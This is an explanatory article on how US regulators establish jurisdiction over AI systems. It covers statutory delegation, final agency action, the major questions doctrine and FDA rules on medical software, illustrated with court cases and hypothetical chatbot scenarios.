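# How regulators decide whether an AI system falls under their jurisdiction

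## Where an agency's authority comes from

In the United States, a federal agency's jurisdiction is its legal power to act on a given product, person, practice or transaction, and that power comes from statutes. Congress directed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review medical devices, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to pursue businesses that deceive their customers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to police the sale of investments. Congress passed the core laws of all three agencies between 1914 and 1938, and few federal statutes of any date mention artificial intelligence (AI). A regulator that wants to act on an AI system therefore usually has to show that the system, or something people do with it, fits words that Congress wrote with other things in mind.

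This is hardest with general-purpose models, which developers build for many kinds of task. The same model may draft contracts for a law firm and keep a lonely teenager company.

### Delegated power

Congress gives an agency power by statute, which lawyers call delegation. Congress may delegate as long as it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's decisions, and the agency may do only what the statute authorizes. The Supreme Court has said that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers power on it (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies*, 2025). Adler concludes in *The Delegation Doctrine* that federal agencies therefore have no inherent power to constrain private firms.

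The rule limits the President too. A President can set an agency's priorities, but the Justice Department's own lawyers have concluded that he cannot move a bureau's statutory duties from one Cabinet department to another without an act of Congress. (If Congress gave a power to the President himself, he can choose which official exercises it.) So a President can use an executive order on AI to press the FDA to use its powers over medical devices more aggressively, but not to transfer those powers to the Commerce Department.

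An agency's power over a subject does not always include power to write rules about it. Hickman and Wildermuth's *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright* sorts grants of rulemaking power by their wording. A specific grant names the topic, such as the joint tax returns of affiliated corporations. A general or "housekeeping" grant names no topic; the food and drug statute, for example, allows regulations for its own "efficient enforcement". A hybrid grant uses that open wording within a section on a particular subject. Now that courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, they argue, judges should leave agencies some discretion under specific and hybrid grants but interpret the law themselves under general ones. If they are right, many AI rules would be harder to defend in court, because an agency applying an old statute to a new technology will often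 have only a general grant to rely on.

In 2024 a federal judge in Texas struck down the FTC's rule against noncompete clauses, which stop workers from joining a rival company. The judge ruled that the general grant of authority the FTC had relied on did not allow it to issue binding substantive rules. The FTC has separate authority to make rules on unfair or deceptive practices, which is the more likely basis for a rule about chatbots.

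### Five kinds of limit

Some laws apply to a type of product. The FDA can regulate a piece of medical software if it is a "device", which depends largely on the maker's intended use for it. Other laws apply to a practice. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", which covers false claims about a chatbot just as it covers false claims about other products. Securities law applies to transactions, so the SEC's power begins when somebody offers or sells a security, whatever software is involved.

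Banking and telephone laws apply to a type of business, so bank supervisors can ask any bank what it does with a chatbot. Export controls apply to items that cross a border, although the Commerce Department, which licenses most exports with both civilian and military uses, also treats releasing controlled source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export.

Congress often combines these limits. Section 5 defines a practice and then exempts whole types of business from the FTC's authority, including banks, federal credit unions, airlines and common carriers such as telephone companies. If a bank and a software firm make the same false promise about the same chatbot, the FTC can proceed only against the software firm. Geography matters less, because the section covers deceptive acts in foreign commerce if they are likely to cause reasonably foreseeable injury in the United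 States or involve material conduct there. A foreign AI company is therefore not exempt merely because it is foreign.

### Why general-purpose models fit badly

Limits by product are the hardest to apply to AI, because the regulator has to identify a system's purpose. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) starts with the older kind of AI, which engineers train for one task. The task of a system that scores loan applicants is set from the beginning, and its developer has often worked with the lender who will use it. Systems that screen job candidates or tenants raise much the same concerns about fairness and explanation as loan scoring, so one set of rules can cover all three.

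A single general-purpose model can score loan applicants, write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code. The stories may contain unsuitable material, the legal documents may invent facts or leak client information, and the code may have security holes. Separate bodies of law, with separate experts, already deal with most of these concerns. A regulator who writes one rule for the model has to leave out the details that made each use worrying. Wang and colleagues argue that the features the uses still share tend to be technical: the model's size and the amount of computing power, or compute, that went into it.

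Those properties are easy to measure but are often poor indicators of harm. A compute threshold can exclude a misinformation bot that needs few resources and include a climate model that needs many. Engineers can also design around it. Wang and colleagues compare this to European law on genetically modified crops, which covered plants altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and fell outside the law's wording. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as those the law covered.

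This is persuasive for harms that depend on how people use a model. It is less persuasive for an ability such as finding flaws in software, which can matter whoever deploys the model and for whatever stated purpose. Wang and colleagues accept technical thresholds as a last resort, where rules about uses would be impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. Thresholds at least let a government step in before anyone deploys the model. Regulators could also test capabilities directly instead of measuring compute, but according to the paper, test scores are only loosely connected with performance on real tasks.

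Intended use is harder to determine when several firms contribute to a product. One company trains the model, a second may fine-tune it (train it further on narrower material), and a third may build it into an app. The model's maker can say, often truthfully, that it had no particular use in mind. The deployer did have one, but may know little about how the model works. Courts generally hesitate to blame the maker of a general tool for what others do with it. Telephone makers, for example, aren't held liable for crimes that people plan over the phone. Liability law has a doctrine for component suppliers, but to apply it judges must be able to distinguish the component from the finished product, and fine-tuning changes the component.

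The European Union's AI Act treats a deployer who changes a system's purpose as its provider. Wang and colleagues want the original makers to be held responsible too, because there are only a few of them and they keep control over the systems they release.

It is hard to base jurisdiction on a system's output, because the law can treat the same words, possibly from the same model, differently depending on how they are used. Suppose a chatbot produces the sentence "Stop the tablets and rest for a week." In a short story that a user asked for, the sentence is speech, with whatever protection the First Amendment gives it. In reply to a worried patient, it is medical advice, and the states license people who give that for a living. In an app that a company sells for managing heart disease, it is a product feature, and the FDA may want evidence that the feature is safe.

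### How an agency claims authority, and how a court gets to rule on it

An agency can assert jurisdiction in several forms, which differ in whom they bind and how soon a company can sue. Most suits are brought under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies act, and courts will hear these suits only if they challenge "final" agency action. Under the Supreme Court's two-part test, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Defining Final Agency Action for APA and CRA Review* (2026), the agency must have finished deciding, and its action must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences.

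A legislative rule, which has the force of law, easily qualifies for judicial review. The agency normally publishes a proposal, takes comments and publishes the final text at least 30 days before it takes effect. A company that must then change its conduct or risk serious penalties can usually sue at once. The default time limit for suing is six years, which runs from the day the rule injures the challenger, not the day the agency issued it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025). A start-up founded after an agency issued a rule can therefore still challenge it years later.

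Guidance is quicker to issue than a binding rule but has less legal force. Agencies use interpretive rules to explain how they read a statute or regulation, and policy statements to explain how they plan to use their discretion, for instance which violations they will leave alone. Neither requires public comment. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) reports that lawyers widely agree that policy statements are not binding, but agree less about interpretive rules. An agency cannot bring a case against a firm for violating a policy statement. According to an older Congressional Research Service report, it must rely on the statute or a binding rule and defend its position as if it had never issued the statement.

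Courts often refuse to review guidance because it often has no legal consequences of its own, but they may review a document labeled guidance if it is binding in practice. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to review Environmental Protection Agency guidance on mining permits because state authorities were free to ignore it. The court did review the agency's guidance on air-pollution monitoring, because state authorities had to act on it despite a standard disclaimer. An AI company that dislikes guidance may therefore have to either obey a document that does not bind it or wait for the agency to bring a case.

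An enforcement case binds only the party in it. Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the FTC serves a complaint, holds a hearing at least 30 days later, and can order the firm to stop the conduct. The firm then has 60 days to petition a federal appeals court, which must accept the FTC's findings of fact if evidence supports them. The court can still decide for itself whether the statute covers the conduct.

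Letters to single companies are the least settled form. Some are binding, such as the "is-informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs a licence for a specified export. Most warn or advise. The FDA wrote to makers of ear candles that it considered their candles adulterated and misbranded medical devices. The makers sued and lost because the warning letters were not final agency action, according to the case summary in Justia's *Holistic Candlers and Consumer, et al. v. FDA, et al* (2012). *D.C. Circuit Rules FTC Opinion Letter Not "Final Agency Action"* (Sheffner, 2018) describes the same ruling on an FTC staff opinion letter about telemarketing technology.

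In May 2026 a different appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, reached the opposite result. The federal road-safety agency had spent more than four years investigating a device that makes brake lights pulse. Its acting chief counsel then wrote to two sellers that the device took vehicles out of compliance with federal law, and that the agency would tell their customers so. Those customers were car dealers, who risked a penalty of up to $27,874 for each device they installed. Judge Grasz (2026), in *Brake Plus NWA, Inc. v. United States Department of Transportation*, held that the sellers could sue, because the agency had applied its reading of the law to their particular product and the threat would have a "powerful coercive effect". One judge dissented, reasoning that the sellers could go on selling and that scaring off their customers would be a practical consequence, not a legal one. The ruling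 decides only that the case can go ahead, but it suggests that an AI company has a better chance of challenging a letter if a senior official signed it, named the product and threatened consequences for ignoring it.

Companies may have another way to get into court. In *Can a Citizen Petition Denial Turn a Warning Letter Into Final Agency Action?*, Dickos (2026) describes a January 2026 decision by a federal court in Florida that let a drug company sue over an FDA warning letter after the FDA refused the company's formal request to withdraw it.

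### Four situations

Suppose a software company sells a version of its chatbot, Pip, that examines photographs of moles and tells patients which ones are cancerous. That version is a medical device, and only the FDA can clear it for sale. The FDA's exclusive authority covers only that decision, so the FTC could also investigate if the company exaggerated Pip's accuracy in its advertisements.

Two regulators can have authority over the same wrong answer from an AI system, each through a different firm. If a bank puts Pip on its website and Pip misstates the fees on a loan, the bank's supervisors can act against the bank. The FTC cannot, but it can act against the software company if that company sold Pip to banks with false claims about its reliability.

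Next, the company offers Pip as a coach for people with diagnosed insomnia. Assume that this too makes Pip a device, and that the FDA announces in a policy statement that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such low-risk software. The FDA then has authority over Pip but chooses not to use it, which lawyers call enforcement discretion. Courts presume that they cannot review a decision not to enforce, so a user harmed by Pip would struggle to force the FDA to act. The company isn't permanently protected either, because the statute still covers Pip and the FDA can change its policy.

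Finally, a student asks Pip about the French Revolution and gets a dull and lopsided answer. No federal agency has authority over that answer, because nobody has sold a device or a security, exported anything or deceived a customer, and the company is neither a bank nor a telephone carrier. The FTC might have had a case if the company had advertised Pip as an impartial historian.

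## Tobacco, power plants and tariffs: when courts demand clear authorization

A product can fit the words of a statute and still fall outside an agency's jurisdiction. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power of vast economic or political significance needs clear authorization from Congress, not just a plausible reading of broad language. The Supreme Court developed this doctrine in cases unrelated to AI, but it could block any agency that relies on old, broad statutory language to regulate AI models.

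### Cigarettes

In 1996 the FDA issued rules restricting the sale and advertising of cigarettes and smokeless tobacco, especially to minors. The food and drug statute defines a drug to include any article, other than food, "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", and defines a device in similar terms. Nicotine seemed to fit the definition of a drug. In the argument transcribed in LSU Law's *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp*, the government's lawyer told the justices that nicotine is highly addictive, that it also works as a sedative, a stimulant and an appetite suppressant, and that the manufacturers knew this. The FDA concluded that nicotine was a drug and that a cigarette was a device for delivering it.

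In *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected the FDA's claim by five votes to four. Justice O'Connor, writing for the majority, assumed for the sake of argument that tobacco could meet the definition even if its makers advertised no medical benefit, and then considered what would follow.

The statute requires the FDA to ensure that devices on the market are safe and effective for their intended use. The FDA had found that tobacco was dangerous and killed hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. A dangerous product with no medical benefit cannot pass the statute's safety tests, so the FDA would have had to ban cigarettes. The FDA replied that a ban would do more harm than regulation, because addicted smokers would suffer withdrawal or turn to a black market. O'Connor answered that the statute requires the FDA to weigh a product's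 risks against that product's medical benefits, and does not let it keep an unsafe product on sale on the grounds that a ban would be worse.

But Congress had plainly decided against a ban. Since 1965 it had passed six statutes on tobacco and health, which dealt with matters such as warning labels and advertising but left the product legal. If cigarettes were devices, the FDA would have to ban them, which would contradict those statutes. O'Connor therefore concluded that cigarettes did not fit the device law.

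The history supported the same conclusion. The FDA had told Congress for decades that it had no authority over tobacco as ordinarily sold, and Congress had legislated on that understanding and rejected bills to give the FDA that authority. O'Connor added the argument that made the case famous only at the end. She wrote that in "extraordinary cases" courts have reason to hesitate before concluding that Congress delegated a decision of such economic and political significance so cryptically.

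Justice Breyer, dissenting for four justices, thought that the statute's words covered nicotine, that its purpose was to protect health, and that the FDA could choose a remedy short of a ban. His reading of the definition is hard to fault. The majority's best argument was the conflict with the six later statutes. An AI company would struggle to find a comparable conflict, since Congress has not enacted a separate body of law to keep AI models on the market. It could more easily reuse the majority's closing argument about significance.

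Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* notes that Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over tobacco in 2009. This was nine years after the Supreme Court ruled that the agency lacked that authority.

### Evictions, coal and student debt

The argument about significance became a doctrine in a series of cases between 2021 and 2026. The two fullest accounts are the Supreme Court's opinions in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022) and *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The government lost all four cases below.

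| Case | Power claimed | Words relied on | Money or people affected | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alabama Association of Realtors* (2021) | A public health agency's nationwide halt to evictions during the Covid-19 pandemic | Regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | Nearly $50 billion | 6–3 |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | Emissions caps that would move electricity generation away from coal | "Best system of emission reduction" | Billions of dollars in compliance costs; tens of thousands of jobs | 6–3 |
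| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | Cancellation of federal student loans | "Waive or modify" | $430 billion; about 43 million borrowers | 6–3 |
| *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) | Presidential tariffs on any product from any country | "Regulate ... importation" | A projected $4 trillion off the federal deficit | 6–3 |

In the eviction case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) relied on a 1944 law. It reasoned that evicted tenants would move in with others and spread the virus, which was probably true. But the law gives examples such as fumigation and pest extermination, and the CDC had never used it for anything like a national housing policy. Congress had also extended an earlier moratorium once and then let it lapse. The Court called the statute a "wafer-thin reed" for so large a measure.

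*West Virginia* concerned the Clean Power Plan, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in 2015. The EPA had previously based limits under the same section on how cleanly a plant could run with the right equipment. The new caps were so strict that no existing coal plant could meet them by running more cleanly. Owners would have to cut their plants' output, invest in gas, wind or solar power, or buy emission allowances. The EPA projected that coal's share of American electricity would fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent by 2030.

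Chief Justice Roberts accepted that such a shift could count as a "system" in the dictionary sense, but said that almost anything could. The Supreme Court gave weight to the context. The EPA had rarely used the section, had admitted in a budget request that planning the electricity grid took expertise it had not traditionally needed, and was adopting a scheme much like one that Congress had repeatedly refused to enact. According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), this was the Court's first majority opinion to refer to the doctrine by name.

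In *Nebraska* the Education Department relied on a 2003 law that lets it "waive or modify" student aid rules in a national emergency. The government argued that judges should read an emergency law generously because it is meant to deal with unforeseen events. The majority was not persuaded, because it thought "modify" meant modest adjustment and that the department had in effect written a new program.

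### Tariffs, and a divided Court

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows a President who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. President Trump used it in 2025 to impose tariffs of 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent at one point.

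Six justices held in *Learning Resources* that the act does not authorize tariffs. Roberts had a majority for two lines of reasoning. The first was that tariffs are taxes, and the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. The second was based on the act's text, which lists nine things a President may do but does not include imposing duties. Many statutes let officials "regulate" something, but the government could not name one in which that word included a power to tax. It conceded, for instance, that the SEC can regulate securities trading but cannot tax it.

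Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that applied the major questions doctrine. Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough. She multiplied the act's nine verbs by its eleven objects to get 99 permitted actions, and noted that the 98 not in dispute raise no revenue. Jackson wrote separately that committee reports from 1941 and 1977 showed Congress meant to let Presidents freeze and control foreign property.

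The three dissenters, Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito, accepted the doctrine but thought the act was clear enough to satisfy it. Their best evidence was a unanimous decision from 1976, a year before Congress passed the act, which held that a President's power to "adjust the imports" of a product included charging licence fees on it. Kavanaugh also found it odd that a President could block all imports from China but not charge a one-dollar tariff on them.

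So no majority applied the doctrine in 2026, although six justices, three on each side of the result, accept some version of it. An agency defending an AI rule might win over Kagan's group if the statute's wording is broad and naturally covers the rule, but it would then need two more votes. If the agency has to strain the wording, it may lose all nine justices.

### What courts owe an agency's reading

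Even when nothing major is at stake, courts now defer less to agencies' interpretations of statutes. Under *Chevron* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so courts must now decide for themselves which reading is best, even when the statute is ambiguous.

Courts still give the agency's view some weight as evidence. They give it more if the agency adopted the view soon after Congress passed the law, has held it consistently, explained it carefully, and drew on facts it knows better than a judge does, and less if the agency has just changed its mind.

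Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress left the choice to the agency. Congress may do this by telling the agency to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then decides only where the agency's discretion ends and whether the agency reasoned sensibly within those limits. Under the device law, a court decides whether a piece of software is a device at all, while the FDA largely decides how much testing gives "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective.

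An agency can satisfy *Loper Bright* and still lose under Gorsuch's version of the major questions doctrine. *Loper Bright* requires the agency's reading of its statute to be the best one, but the best reading of vague words may fall short of the clear statement that Gorsuch's version requires.

### The signs of a major question

Gorsuch set out the fullest list of signs in a concurrence in *West Virginia*. In his approach, a court asks whether the agency is claiming an extraordinary power and, if so, whether Congress clearly granted it.

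A power looks extraordinary if it would settle a matter of great political controversy, govern a large part of the economy, or force private parties to spend billions of dollars. It also looks extraordinary if it intrudes on an area that states traditionally govern, or if Congress has considered and rejected similar measures. Kagan objected in dissent that failed bills are no evidence of what an earlier statute means. Gorsuch replied that courts use them only to judge whether the question is major.

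To decide whether the grant of authority is clear, a court looks at where the words sit in the statute, since Congress rarely hides a sweeping power in a minor or gap-filling provision. It also considers the statute's age, the problem Congress was trying to solve, whether the agency has read the statute this way before, and whether the policy matches the agency's expertise. Gorsuch acknowledged that an old statute can still apply to new things, but using it on a different kind of problem is a warning sign.

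Only Alito joined that concurrence, so the list is not binding. Kavanaugh's 2026 dissent still used the same four clues about clarity, and Gorsuch agreed with most of its description of them. Others read *West Virginia* more narrowly. Policy Integrity, a think tank, told the SEC in a comment on a proposed rule that under the case, the doctrine applies only if an agency's action is "unheralded" and also represents a "transformative" change in its authority. On that reading, high cost alone does not trigger the doctrine.

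### Is national security different?

The government asked for two exceptions to the clear-authorization requirement in the tariff case. Roberts rejected the one for emergency statutes, as the majority had in *Nebraska*, and added that emergency powers tend to produce emergencies. Dozens of emergencies declared under the 1977 act are still in force, including the one over the Iranian hostage crisis.

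The proposed exception for foreign affairs is more serious. Kavanaugh argued that Congress often means to give Presidents wide discretion in dealing with other countries, so courts should not demand unusually clear authorization there. Gorsuch would relax the doctrine only where the President has some constitutional power of his own, such as command of the armed forces. The government had conceded that he has no such power over tariffs in peacetime. Gorsuch also worried that Kavanaugh's test was too broad, since almost any large policy can serve a foreign purpose. Climate change and pandemics cross borders too, and the Court had applied the doctrine to both. Kavanaugh suggested that sorting out which powers belong to the President alone would be chaotic.

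The Supreme Court did not settle the question for powers other than tariffs. Roberts allowed that Congress may well intend to give Presidents flexibility in many foreign affairs and national security matters, but only three justices supported this part of his opinion, and Kagan's group did not need to address the question. The answer could affect any broad use of export controls against AI companies, including the Commerce Department's 2026 directive to Anthropic. Gorsuch's test might not help the government much there, because regulating foreign commerce is one of Congress's powers, and a statute that expressly authorizes export controls would help it more.

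### Objections to the doctrine

Kagan objects mainly that the doctrine lets judges override what Congress wrote. Members of Congress know they cannot foresee every problem, so they sometimes deliberately choose broad words and leave specialists to apply them. A court that then demands specific words is refusing to carry out Congress's instruction. Her objection is especially strong for a technology like AI that changes faster than Congress legislates.

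Gorsuch replies that the doctrine protects Congress. Officials have a strong incentive to find new powers in old statutes, and a court's mistake in their favor is hard to undo. The President can veto a bill that would take the power back, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. This is a good argument, but a court's mistake in denying a power is also hard to undo, because Congress has to pass a new law to supply it. That took nine years in the case of tobacco.

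Critics also call the doctrine a recent invention. Gorsuch answered with precedents going back to 1765. In one from 1786, an English court ruled against a cutlers' company that had seized badly made forks, because Parliament had not expressly given it the power to confiscate. He also relied on an 1897 decision that denied a federal commission the power to set railroad rates. Barrett was not persuaded that these cases establish a special rule for federal courts. She reads the American railroad cases as attempts to work out what the legislature had meant.

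Barrett defends a milder version of the doctrine with an example in her *Nebraska* concurrence. A parent hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. The children have fun, but most people would say she exceeded her instructions. Barrett thinks this is how people understand words in context, and that other context could authorize the trip, such as park tickets the parent left on the counter. Gorsuch answers that the relevant context is a rule about delegated power, because the same words would have allowed the children's other parent to take the trip. Barrett would accept less obvious clues that Congress granted an agency a major power, while she understands Gorsuch to insist on precise language.

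It is also unsettled exactly what counts as a major question or as clear authorization. The doctrine has no dollar threshold, and its clues are better for identifying extreme cases than for deciding close ones. In *Learning Resources*, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh applied the same four clues to the same tariffs. Kavanaugh thought they favored the President, while Gorsuch counted three of the four against the President. Kavanaugh also accused the other side of requiring magic words, and Gorsuch replied that "tax on imported goods" or any similar phrase would have been enough.

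### Two invented rules

Suppose the FTC issues a rule requiring developers to get a licence from it before training a model above a certain amount of compute. It argues that training a powerful model without outside safety checks is an "unfair" practice under Section 5.

Almost every sign counts against such a rule. It would let the FTC decide who may enter one of the country's most valuable industries and on what terms, with billions of dollars of investment at stake. The words it would rest on are broad and date from 1938, when Congress was concerned with businesses that mistreated their customers. The FTC enforces Section 5 mainly by stopping or penalizing bad conduct and does not use it to license whole industries, which would also count against the rule. In 1941 the Court refused to let the FTC regulate candy sales within a single state, partly because the FTC had not claimed such a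 power before and had failed to get it from Congress. Roberts relied on that decision in *West Virginia*.

A licensing requirement would also fit poorly with the rest of the statute. Section 5 exempts banks, so a bank could train the same model without a licence, which would be a strange gap in a safety regime. The FTC's experience is in consumer protection and competition, not in testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Congress has required approval before other products reach the market, including many medical devices, but it wrote nothing similar into Section 5.

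The FTC could plausibly answer that Congress chose the word "unfair" because it could not list every harmful practice in advance. Congress later defined unfairness as substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh, and a dangerous model might cause such injury. Kagan's approach leaves more room for this argument than Gorsuch's does, but even she would ask whether Congress has ever delegated a licensing power in such words. The rule would probably fail, which partly supports the wider claim that no federal agency can restrict frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

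A narrower FTC rule would be much safer. A ban on advertising safety tests that a company never carried out would address deception, which is the FTC's usual work, and would cost honest companies little.

Now suppose the FDA issues a rule on software that looks for tumors and fractures in X-rays. Makers must show, before selling the software, that it is accurate in patients of different ages and on the common types of X-ray machine. The device definition covers products intended for diagnosing disease, as this software is. When Congress removed some kinds of medical software from the definition in 2016, it kept software that analyzes medical images. The FDA has reviewed such products since the 1990s, so it would not be claiming a new power, and judging whether a diagnostic tool works is within its expertise.

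The rule would also avoid the contradiction that defeated the FDA in *Brown & Williamson*. A good X-ray program can pass the device law's safety tests, which cigarettes could not, and it offers the kind of benefit to patients that the law requires the FDA to weigh against the risks. The rule would affect only one line of software products. A company could still challenge the FDA's evidence or argue that the testing requirements were unreasonable, but it would have little chance of showing that the FDA lacked jurisdiction.

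The FDA could lose that advantage if it claimed broader authority. Many general-purpose models will comment on an X-ray if a user uploads one. If the FDA declared all of them devices solely because of that possible use, it would be claiming authority over much of the AI industry. Judges would then have reason to ask whether Congress meant to grant that authority, as they did with cigarettes, and the FDA would also have to show that the makers intended their models for diagnosis.

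## Medical chatbots and the FDA's definition of a device

To decide whether software is a medical device, the FDA first looks at the definition in section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and at evidence of how the maker intends the software to be used. A general-purpose model is therefore not a device merely because it can comment on an X-ray. The FDA then checks whether the software is one of the kinds that Congress removed from the definition in 2016, which include certain tools that advise doctors but not tools that advise patients about treatment.

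### The definition and the evidence of intent

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) quotes the definition, which lists objects such as an "instrument", a "machine" or a "contrivance" and extends to any "similar or related article". Such an object is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing a disease or other condition, for curing, treating, mitigating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. For example, a phone camera sold for family photographs is not a device, but an attachment that turns the camera into a melanoma detector is.

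The FDA does not have to accept a company's own account of its intentions. Under the regulation that the FDA cites in its *Warning Letter* (2025) to the fitness company Whoop, evidence of intent includes what a company says about a product, such as in advertisements, and how it designs and distributes the product. Design evidence can include the colors on a screen.

How customers use a product is weaker evidence of the company's intent. Under the same regulation, a company's knowledge that health professionals use an already authorized device in a new way does not by itself show that the company intends that use. This provision does not mention consumers or products that the FDA has never reviewed, so the FDA could still argue that widespread medical use of a chatbot, combined with other evidence, shows the company's intent, much as it relied on cigarette makers' knowledge of why people smoked.

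The FDA applies the definition of a device to each software function separately. One app can contain a function that is a device and several that are not, so it makes little sense to ask whether a language model as a whole is a device.

### What Congress excluded

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took several kinds of software out of the definition. One exclusion covers software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" that has nothing to do with diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Another, in section 520(o)(1)(E), covers clinical decision support, which is software that helps clinicians decide what to do for a patient. As the FDA explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a maker must intend such software to meet all four of these criteria:

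1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives that professional recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
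4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, instead of relying primarily on them to decide about an individual patient.

The FDA treats a single blood glucose result from a laboratory as medical information, but it treats the readings of a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, so software that analyzes them fails the first criterion. A photograph counts as a medical image if software analyzes it for a medical purpose, even if the person who took it had no such purpose.

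Software that advises patients cannot meet the third and fourth criteria, because both require a health care professional. Accuracy and clear explanations do not change this. Congress evidently expected a clinician to catch bad recommendations, which patients usually cannot do. The FDA concludes that software that supports or gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Taken literally, this is too broad, because software that does not qualify for an exclusion is a device only if it falls within section 201(h), and an app that recommends going to bed earlier may not.

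The fourth criterion poses a problem for language models even when only doctors use them. The FDA recommends giving the doctor a plain description of how developers built and validated the software, what data they used and what patient information is missing. It is also concerned about automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, and considers that a doctor making an urgent decision has no time for a proper review. A language model can write a fluent justification for a diagnosis, with references, that may not describe how the model reached the diagnosis. The doctor can check the references against the patient's record, which may be enough if the model's answer is actually based on them.

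The health secretary can bring excluded software back under the device rules on finding that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must do this by a final order, after notice and public comment.

### The guidance of January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA reissued two nonbinding guidance documents, one on decision support and one on general wellness products. It corrected a detail in the decision support guidance on 29 January.

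The main change for decision support concerned software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA had read the statute's plural "recommendations" to mean that software must offer a list of options. A program that suggested one drug was therefore a device, even if only one drug made medical sense. Critics thought the FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and it meets the other criteria.

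According to the law firm Covington, the FDA still reads the statute the same way and has only agreed not to enforce that reading. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, from the law firm Cooley, says single-answer software can now count as "non-device", which is looser than the FDA's own wording. The difference matters to a company whose business depends on such a tool, because the FDA can withdraw its forbearance when it next revises its guidance. The company might do better in court, because since *Loper Bright* a judge would decide, without deferring to the FDA, whether one suggestion can satisfy a statute that uses the plural "recommendations".

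The FDA extended the same leniency to some risk scores. It will leave alone a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from blood pressure, weight, smoking and a blood test, but not one that predicts either event within 24 hours. It also moved its objection to urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, which addressed a complaint about statutory wording but changed little in practice. Covington notes that the guidance does not address AI, consumer health chatbots or prescription renewals written by AI.

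The FDA changed its wellness guidance more. It already left low-risk products alone if their makers intended them only for general wellness, and it now accepts that these can include wearables that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation without piercing the skin. Such a product must not diagnose disease, replace an authorized device or prompt specific medical action, and its maker must validate any numbers that resemble clinical readings. The product may suggest seeing a professional when a reading is out of range, but it may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

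A company's legal position depends on whether Congress excluded its software from the definition of a device or the FDA merely chooses not to enforce the rules. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) makes this distinction for wellness products. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is outside the definition, while software that links a healthy lifestyle to a chronic disease is protected only by the FDA's enforcement discretion. The same distinction applies to decision support software.

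| Type of software | Outside the definition by statute | Covered or possibly covered, but the FDA does not intend to enforce | Device rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy living | An app that plays relaxing music | An app that tracks sleep and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety" | An app that treats an anxiety disorder |
| Advice to doctors | A ranked list of glaucoma treatments whose basis the doctor can review | One recommended antibiotic, if only one is clinically appropriate | A sepsis alarm |
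| Advice to patients | Nothing under the decision support exclusion | Some symptom checkers | A calculator of insulin doses for a diabetic patient |

### Whoop's blood pressure readings

In 2025 Whoop offered a feature on its fitness band that estimated the wearer's blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow during sleep, after a one-time calibration with an ordinary cuff. Whoop regarded this as a wellness feature. The FDA met with the company twice in May, failed to persuade it otherwise, and sent a warning letter in July.

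The FDA argued that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the label says. It had cleared other blood pressure monitors as devices even though their labels did not mention diagnosis. It also pointed out that Whoop advertised "medical-grade" insights on its website and showed each reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge in its app.

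The FDA decided that the wellness exclusion did not cover Whoop's feature because the feature was related to diagnosis, and that its policy of leaving low-risk products alone did not apply because blood pressure estimates were not low-risk. A falsely low reading might reassure somebody who needed treatment and eventually contribute to a stroke. Whoop's disclaimers could not outweigh what the feature was designed to do, and the FDA added that some people were using it to monitor their hypertension.

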